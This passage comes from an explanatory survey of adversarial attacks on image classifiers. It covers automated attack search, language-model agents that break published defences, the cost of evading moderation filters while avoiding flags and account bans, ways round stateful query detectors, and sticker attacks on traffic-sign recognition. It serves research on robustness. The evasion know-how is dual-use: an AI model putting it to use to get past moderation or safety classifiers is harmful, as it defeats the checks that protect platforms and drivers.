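Reordering standard attacks helps little if a defence disables all of them. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. In the earlier example, the defender rounds every input to the nearest 0.1, and the attacker makes an adaptive attack by leaving out the rounding when she computes her gradient.

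Designing an adaptive attack usually takes an expert much trial and error. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes how Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences by hand in 2020, using nine different losses. The designers of all 13 had tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak.

Yao and colleagues noticed that experts keep making the same kinds of changes when they adapt attacks to particular defenses, and built A³, a tool that searches over these changes. It can choose among eight attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, NES and Square, and adjust their settings. It can also choose the loss, compute it from either logits or probabilities, and alter the network.

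A³ can either delete a network layer whose input and output have the same size, or keep the layer for the forward pass and use the gradient of a smooth stand-in for the backward pass. For the rounding defence, the stand-in could simply return its input, which would restore the slopes (3, 4). The altered network is a kind of substitute model made from the target itself. A³ uses it only to compute the perturbation, then checks the result on the real defence.

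#### How the search works

A³ first chooses which changes to make to the network by testing each possible change with a standard attack. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for its success on the images where the earlier ones failed. Each attack starts from the original image, unlike those in Mao and colleagues' sequences.

For each place in the sequence, A³ tries 64 candidates on 100 images. Like HO-FMN, it chooses settings using a statistical model of earlier trials. It then tests the best 16 candidates on 200 images, and the best four of those on 400. This takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images. Testing all 64 candidates on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 640,000.

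Candidate attacks often tie when they are tested on only 100 images, so the score also includes the loss that each attack reaches. When Yao and colleagues made the search space four times larger by adding useless options (random attacks and dummy losses), A³ took only 1.5 times as long to find equally strong attacks.

#### Where it helped

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. To keep the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack the smooth stand-ins too. A³ lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack on ten of the defences, and by nearly 51 points on one.

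The gains came from defences with a special mechanism, such as masked gradients, random changes to the input, or a detector that rejects suspicious images. The two tools' results differed by less than 0.1 points on five leading models that relied on better adversarial training. Either those models have few errors left to find within the budget, or all the attacks in the search space miss the same errors.

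Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with expert-designed attacks on three defences. When a defence includes a detector, an altered image counts as an error only if the detector accepts it.

| Defence | Robust accuracy: AutoAttack | Robust accuracy: A³ | Robust accuracy: hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that rejects low-confidence answers | 77.6% | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| Masked gradients | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
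| Detector that overconfident answers set off | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

The experts did better on all three defences, though on the first A³ came much closer to their result than AutoAttack did. When Yao and colleagues let A³ use eight attacks instead of three, robust accuracy on that defence fell to 26.9 per cent, below the expert's figure. For the second defence, they removed NES, the attack known to break it, from the search space to see whether A³ could find another way. On the third, A³ succeeded with a fairly weak attack, because a stronger one would have made the model overconfident and set off the detector.

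A³ can also stop too early. With its usual time limit, it left one defence with a robust accuracy of 63.6 per cent, close to AutoAttack's 64.9. With a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack, it reduced the accuracy to 17.7 per cent. The search took about 26 hours with the longer limit, and the attack took another 38.

The attacks that A³ finds often run faster than AutoAttack, but A³ was slower on all 24 defences when search time was included. On one leading model, AutoAttack took 818 minutes, while A³ took 761 minutes to search and 226 to attack. A³ also starts each search from scratch, so earlier searches don't speed up later ones. Yao and colleagues suggest meta-learning as a remedy.

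### Searching over small programs

A³ can only combine parts that people have already written, and Yao and colleagues thought automated tools could not produce truly new attacks. Fu, Dong and colleagues tried to find new ones by searching over short programs in *AutoDA* (2022), first published as *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

AutoDA searches for attacks that use only the model's predicted label. It keeps the outer loop of the Boundary Attack, which accepts a proposed point only if the model mislabels it and it is closer to the original input than the current one. AutoDA searches only for the function that proposes the point. This function takes the original input x₀, the current adversarial example x and a list of random numbers n, and combines them using ten mathematical operations and no loops.

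One such program might be

proposal = x + 0.1 × (x₀ − x) + 0.1 × d × n,

where d is the distance between x and x₀. In the circle example, the original is (2, 0) and points inside the circle have the wrong label. If x is (0, 0.8) and the random numbers are (0.3, −0.5), the program proposes (0.26, 0.61). This point is still inside the circle, and its distance from the original is 1.84 instead of 2.15, so the attack keeps it.

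The same program would be useless on a CIFAR-10 image. If the random numbers follow a standard normal distribution, a list of 3,072 of them has a length of about 55. The random part of the step would then be about 5.5 times the distance to the original, so almost every proposal would be further from the original. AutoDA rejects such programs before making any queries.

Fu and colleagues generated about 125 billion random programs. According to their slides, 45.5 per cent failed because they did not use all three inputs, and 54.5 per cent because they did not bring the point closer to the original. Only 0.028 per cent, or about 35 million, passed both checks.

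AutoDA scores a program by its distortion ratio, the distance from the original image at the end of the attack divided by the distance at the start. It tests each program for 100 steps on a few images, then retests only the best program in each batch for 10,000 steps. The target is a small classifier that distinguishes two CIFAR-10 classes and can process more than 60,000 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, the search's limit of 25 billion queries would take just under five days.

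The lowest ratio averaged 0.018 over 50 runs, so the final distance was under 2 per cent of the starting distance. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.0004. This kind of random search therefore seems to reach about the same quality each time, and a much longer search might not find much better programs.

#### Comparison with hand-made attacks

Fu and colleagues ran the two best programs, which had 10 and 13 statements, on larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. On CIFAR-10, both were much stronger than the Boundary Attack. They shrank the perturbation faster than the best hand-made attacks for about the first 7,000 queries, but Sign-OPT, a 2020 attack that estimates a gradient from labels, ended with slightly smaller perturbations. The programs therefore suit an attacker who has a few thousand queries better than one who wants the smallest perturbation.

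The experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how good a random walk can be, but gives little evidence about whether better attacks of other kinds exist. Their conclusion that the expert-designed attacks are near the best possible in the search space does not quite follow. The search clearly beat the Boundary Attack, which is in that space. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are outside it, because they use many queries to estimate a direction before they move, which a function that proposes one point at a time cannot do.

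#### A language model as the programmer

AutoDA assembled its 125 billion programs at random, so nearly all of them were worthless. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the candidates instead. It kept the random-walk loop and again searched only for the function that proposes the next point.

In the first prompt, Guo and colleagues describe the function's inputs, list operations such as addition, dot products and L2 norms, and ask the language model for a new algorithm. One input is a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that rises when more proposals cause errors, so the program can use it to lengthen or shorten its steps. A test script runs each program and measures the average L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial examples it finds. The researchers then give the model two programs to combine into a better one, or one program to change slightly.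 They keep the programs with the shortest distances and repeat the process.

The language model writes ordinary code, so Guo and colleagues did not need AutoDA's special programming language, which the AutoDA team wrote about 6,000 lines of code to support. Guo's team estimates that their method takes one or two days, compared with one or two months for designing an attack by hand or building a tool like AutoDA. On CIFAR-10, they report higher success rates and better efficiency than existing attacks, but a single dataset of small images is a narrow test.

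Guo and colleagues emphasise that all the initial programs came from the language model, not from human designs. But the model had probably seen descriptions or code of published label-only attacks in its training data, so it is hard to say how much the model invented. People also chose the loop and the list of operations.

### Agents that attack published defences

A language-model agent can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it, much as an expert does when designing an adaptive attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this.

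The benchmark has 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 24 come from a Google self-study course, whose designers rewrote defences from the literature as simply as possible for teaching. The other 51 are research code. In a March 2025 version of the work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe filtering over 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code. They could not get most of that code to run, even after hours of effort, which left 46 papers and 51 implementations.

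For each defence, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the model's forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The agent may use any method and any amount of computation.

A defence counts as broken if the attack brings its accuracy below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. A model that classifies 80 per cent of unaltered images correctly is broken if its accuracy under attack falls below 40 per cent. Some defences may be impossible to break by this rule. In Yao and colleagues' tests, for example, one adversarially trained model kept an accuracy of 62.8 per cent under attack, and the threshold can never be higher than 50 per cent. The benchmark includes only a few defences of that type,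 but they may still make a perfect score impossible.

The results below date from 2025.

| Language model in the agent | Teaching exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do on research code. Sonnet 3.5's figure for real defences is uncertain because the March version gives it as 6 in one place and 9 in another.

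#### Where the agents got stuck

Carlini and colleagues had their agent work in four stages: run the model on an image, make the model differentiable, take one step of the fast gradient sign method, and extend this to a full PGD attack. General-purpose coding agents without these stages broke none of the defences. The table shows Sonnet 3.7's results on the 51 real defences.

| Stage | Defences that passed it |
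|---|---|
| Run the model | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| One gradient step | 13 |
| Full PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. Many defences alter the image with complicated Python code, which the agent could not rewrite as operations on arrays of numbers. Some defences were random, and the agent threw away correct solutions because their outputs did not exactly match the original's.

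Old software caused many of the failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated machine-learning library. In the logs, the agents called functions that do not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. If all 16 were among the real defences, Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the other 35, or 31 per cent. Old code would then explain a good part of the gap between its success rates of 21 per cent on real defences and 54 per cent on exercises.

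The later failures had more to do with the defences. In one case the agent needed a gradient for a step that had none, so it wrote one that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent sometimes took many steps without getting closer to an error and never found the right repair. Experts designing adaptive attacks spend much of their effort on this problem.

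Giving the agent the paper that described the defence made no difference or made the results worse, probably because the agent got stuck before the description became useful. Giving it a paper that explained how to break the defence did not raise success rates significantly either. This makes it less likely that the agents succeeded by remembering published attacks, although researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the defences.

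The attempts cost about $0.51 per defence for Sonnet 3.5 and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. At those prices, a developer could afford to run an agent against every new defence before publishing it, even if the agent usually failed.

The logs listed in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* come from GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. They do not cover Opus 4, so newer agents may fail for other reasons. Success on real defences rose from 21 per cent for the best agent in March 2025 to 30 per cent for Opus 4 in the version published that July, so the 2025 figures probably understate what newer models can do. In March 2026, a report known as *Claudini* described coding agents that devised stronger attack algorithms against language models than the published ones.

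## Attacks on deployed systems

The coding agents in AutoAdvExBench had full access to the defences they attacked. Attackers of deployed systems usually lack this access, and the image that reaches the model may differ from the one they sent.

Many services resize, crop or compress an upload before classifying it. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel photograph to 224 × 224 by keeping a regular sample of the pixels. It discards 95 per cent of them, so an attacker who changes one random pixel at a time learns nothing from about 19 of every 20 trials. If the service averages neighbouring pixels instead, opposite changes to those pixels can cancel out.

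Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that services usually expect 8-bit images, but label-only attacks normally rely on much finer steps. RayS, for example, measures the size of its perturbation to within 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On a real service it can detect only improvements of a whole step, so it ends with larger perturbations.

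The model may also be only one of several checks that the attacker has to get past. A moderation system, for example, may run a second classifier or pass doubtful images to a person. If three checks each miss half of the attacker's images and their errors are independent, one image in eight gets past all three. In practice the share is probably higher, because perturbations that fool one model often fool others.

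Researchers have fooled Google Cloud Vision, classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, the image-tagging service Imagga and several closed vision-language models. Those tests show what an attacker can do when the service answers every query. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the services in earlier label-only tests did not appear to monitor for inappropriate queries.

### The price of a query

Assume that a service charges $1 per 1,000 images, which is an illustrative figure and not any provider's price. The query counts come from the tests described earlier.

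| Attack | Queries | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, scores visible, any wrong label | 197 | $0.20 per image |
| RayS, label only, any wrong label | 748 | $0.75 per image |
| NES, scores visible, chosen label | 11,550 | $11.55 per image |
| NES, label only, chosen label | 2.7 million | $2,700 per image |
| Substitute trained on the target's labels | 6,400 | $6.40 once, for any number of images |

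At this price, only the label-only version of NES would be too expensive to run. Limits on use could also stop it. The social network X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, and at that rate one account would need about three years to make 2.7 million queries.

### Counting only flagged queries

A filter for nudity or malware treats queries unequally. If it lets an image through, nothing happens to the sender, but if it flags the image, the service may suspend the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

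cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.

In one study, researchers ran existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if it still received the label the attacker wanted to avoid. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged, including 84 per cent of the Boundary Attack's.

These attacks rank the same by total queries as by flagged queries. The ranking changes only when the attacker redesigns an attack to avoid flags.

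Label-only attacks often measure how far the decision boundary lies along a line. Bisecting a range of 0 to 1 down to 0.001 takes ten queries, and about five of them land on the flagged side. The attacker can instead start from an altered image that passes the filter and move towards the original in steps of 0.001 until the filter flags a query. This can take 1,000 queries but triggers only one flag. As a compromise, she can take steps of about 0.03 until the first flag, go back one step and continue in steps of 0.001, which takes at most about 64 queries and two flags. (The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.)

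This method does little for HopSkipJump, which spends 93 per cent of its queries testing random directions around a boundary point. Each of those queries has a roughly even chance of being flagged. OPT, an older attack, spends almost all its queries measuring distances, so the attacker can apply the method to nearly all of them. The redesigned version, Stealthy OPT, needed 686 flagged queries, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump.

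The next table converts these results into dollar costs. It again assumes that 1,000 queries cost $1, and also that a new account costs $2. Each account lasts for seven flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues take this figure from Meta's published rules, under which seven violations lead to a one-day restriction on posting. All the attacks reach a median L2 distance of 10.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts | Cost per image |
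|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 137 | $276 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 219 | $441 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 | $1,103 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 | $1,432 |
| Stealthy OPT | about 1.67 million | 686 | 98 | $1,871 |

Stealthy OPT makes the fewest flagged queries but costs the most, because it sends so many ordinary queries. It is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000 on large social networks, so either attack could be cheaper there.

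Avoiding flags clearly helps attacks that use L-infinity perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS and a redesigned version on a commercial filter for sexual content, using 200 images that a different classifier had labelled as unsafe. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and the filter flagged 172 of them. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, but the filter flagged only 79. At seven flags per account, the redesigned attack would need 12 accounts per image instead of 25. The perturbations were four times the usual 8/255 and noticeable, but they did not change what the images showed.

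*Rewriting the Budget* objects that ordinary queries are limited too. The version of HopSkipJump that avoids flags sends about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts suspended, while the million ordinary posts would use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts.

The paper proposes bisecting unevenly. If a flagged query counts as much as c ordinary ones, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the range. This is ordinary bisection when c = 1 and becomes the step-by-step search when c is very large. When c = 1,000, the weighted query count for ordinary bisection is about 2.5 times that for uneven bisection. The attack also moves its test directions slightly towards the unflagged side and gives more weight to flagged answers, which are rarer. In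 some settings, these changes cut the total weighted count by up to 40 per cent compared with earlier attacks.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without triggering any flags, but the attack succeeds less often. If she trains her substitute model on the target's outputs, she again has to submit images that the target will flag.

### Detectors for series of similar queries

A service can also look for signs of a query attack, which sends many slightly different versions of one image. Ordinary users rarely do this. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries and encodes each image with a network trained to place similar images close together. The service closes the account when a new query lies too close to several earlier ones, so the difficulty of an attack can be measured by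 the number of accounts the attacker loses.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images would trigger it. At that rate, a million legitimate queries a day would still produce about 1,000 false alarms.

An attacker with many accounts can spread queries among them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence designed for this case. The system compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It computes short codes from many small pieces of each image and stores a sample of them. Two nearly identical images share many codes, and looking up a code takes little time however many queries the service has stored. In its developers' tests, Blacklight recognised four of five kinds of attack within two to six queries and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within 40. When it rejected every query it recognised, no attack succeeded.

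These results did not hold against attackers who adapted. A later method uses the detector's rejections to find how different successive queries must be to avoid detection, then makes them only that different. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks using this method succeeded 78 per cent of the time against Blacklight and 88 per cent against PIHA, a similar detector.

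Their own detector links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack tends to produce a cluster of trial queries, then a step forward, then another cluster, even when no two queries are suspiciously close. The detector cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 4 per cent. But that attack existed before the detector, and Blacklight had also looked strong in its developers' tests.

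A defender could make the similarity threshold stricter, but then more honest users would trigger it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

Security cameras are a good example of the problem because they produce long series of nearly identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with ImageNet photographs and camera stills.

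| Detector | Attack queries detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned on the test mixture | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

Stills made up almost 30 per cent of the images from honest users, so a service whose users send few stills would see fewer false alarms. The new detector first collects similar queries, then tests whether the model's scores for them depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores, whereas a camera takes its next picture regardless of the answer.

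In a small test, the adaptive method that had defeated Blacklight found no adversarial example within 50,000 queries. But that method was built to get past similarity checks, and Lee and colleagues did not test an attack designed to hide the pattern in the scores. Detectors of this kind cannot detect a transfer attack, because it does not send a series of queries.

### Perturbations on physical objects

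An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign does not control the image at all. The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and a perturbation that works in one view may fail in the next. She therefore optimises over many views at once:

maximise the average over views v of loss(v(x + δ), y), within the limits on δ.

Each v is a random change such as a rotation, a shift or a different brightness. The attack is called expectation over transformation. At every step, it draws several of these changes, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients.

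A perturbation that works from many angles is usually much larger than the minimum needed for any one of them, as a linear example shows. Suppose the score has slopes (3, 4) in one view and (3, −4) in another. The best L-infinity change for the first view alone is (−ε, −ε), which lowers the score there by 7ε but raises it by ε in the second view. The average of the slopes is (3, 0), and following it gives the change (−ε, 0), which lowers the score by 3ε in both views. Lowering the first view's score by 7ε this way takes a change 7/3 times as large.

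NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows the difference between a digital and a physical attack. In 20 steps, a gradient search with full access to PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model, altered a picture of a red traffic light so that the model output "go" in response to "should I stop or go?". NVIDIA also made patches that cover only part of the picture, but warns that they would probably fail as real stickers because they need pixel-perfect placement. Optimising the patches over random movements and lighting would make them more robust.

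The best-known physical attack used stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used varied images of the sign to optimise the stickers, which were a few black and white rectangles. Their classifier gave the intended wrong label for every photograph taken in the laboratory and for 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. Both tests used a research classifier, not a vehicle's own sign-recognition system.

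#### Tests on production cars

Two later studies tested commercial systems and reached different conclusions. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four production cars from popular brands, all of model year 2023 or 2024.

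Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They computed the stickers on two research models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign by driving towards them at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, three times for each combination of sign, attack, research model and car.

Of 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models.

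Part of the reason may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second and then hidden for a minute still counted as present until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If they have a 90 per cent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, they have only a 35 per cent chance of working at all ten. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because that attack has to work only once. With a 10 per cent chance at each of ten independent moments, it would have a 65 per cent chance of success.

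Wang and colleagues recalculated published results on this basis. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory cannot explain all the failures on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Some attacks may have failed because the cars' models differ too much from the two substitutes.

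#### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A vehicle can also judge an object's distance wrongly. Two cameras side by side see the same point at slightly different positions in their images, and the shift between those positions gives the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres between the cameras, a shift of 10 pixels means a distance of 12 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and find a shift of 15 pixels, which would put the object only 8 metres away.

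The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces a study of this weakness led by Sara Rampazzi. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the car closer than it was. The university says the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking, but it does not say that a vehicle braked or give success rates.

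The same error affected several sensors, hand-written algorithms and learned models, and ordinary fences can cause it without an attacker. It therefore comes from the way stereo vision matches points, so better training alone may not remove it. The team also developed defences and used a real vehicle at a test site, but the announcement does not make clear whether they tested the attack, the defences or both.

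| Work | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Research classifier, on frames filmed from a car | Intended wrong label in 84.8% of frames |
| NVIDIA | Open vision-language model, on digital images | Changed the answer from "stop" to "go" |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | One commercial car's perception system, while driving | Consistent errors, according to the study |
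| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars, while driving | 2 of 30 combinations succeeded |
| University of Florida | Stereo sensors, algorithms and models, with some tests on a vehicle | Wrong distances; no reported braking |

### What real attackers do

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems for gain mostly use simple tricks. In one case study, they examine phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The pages' makers had used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which require no model or optimisation.

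MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains cases of this kind. In one, fraudsters got past a face-recognition check in China's tax system by turning bought photographs into videos and feeding them to a phone in place of its camera's output. In another, security researchers got malware past a detector made by the company Cylance by adding strings taken from a harmless program. Because the catalogue includes exercises like this one as well as real incidents, the number of entries is not a count of crimes.

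The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists evasion as one of the main classes of attack, alongside poisoning and privacy attacks. According to the taxonomy, many evasion attacks have occurred only in research settings, but there have been real cases in face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification.

Such records probably miss some attacks. A filter does not record which images it wrongly lets through, and someone who finds one later may not recognise a small perturbation. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses gradient or query attacks. The effort these attacks require is a stronger reason to doubt that anyone uses them. An attacker who can blur a logo in a minute gains little from a search that needs hundreds of queries and a dozen accounts, unless the simple tricks stop working.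 As with altered programs, the attacker also rarely needs to keep the change small.

### Perturbations as protection

The same methods can serve someone who wants a model to fail. Shahgir and colleagues list three such uses: making CAPTCHAs harder for automated agents, keeping faces in photographs from being recognised, and discouraging companies from training on images without permission. Small perturbations matter here, because the owner wants people to see the picture as it was. (A shield against training works by spoiling the training data, so it is closer to poisoning than to an adversarial example.)

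The owner of the photographs is then in the position of a weak black-box attacker. She does not know which models will process her pictures, so the perturbation has to transfer to all of them. Current transfer attacks are not that reliable. For most images, even the strongest attack in Shahgir and colleagues' tests failed to make GPT-6.1 Sol describe the chosen target. A protective perturbation might succeed more often, since any misreading could be enough, but the tests did not measure that.

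Protecting a large collection also takes a lot of computation. At the speed measured for PRAFAttack, protecting a million images would take about three and a half years on one machine. A generator such as SPARK is much faster but less successful on unfamiliar images.

The owner of a photograph also has to protect it against every later model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the owner alters a photograph once, before publishing it, while the company that collects it can wait for a better model or train one on altered pictures. The owner cannot update copies that others have already downloaded. If each of five models had an independent 90 per cent chance of misreading a picture, only 59 per cent of the pictures would stay protected from all five.
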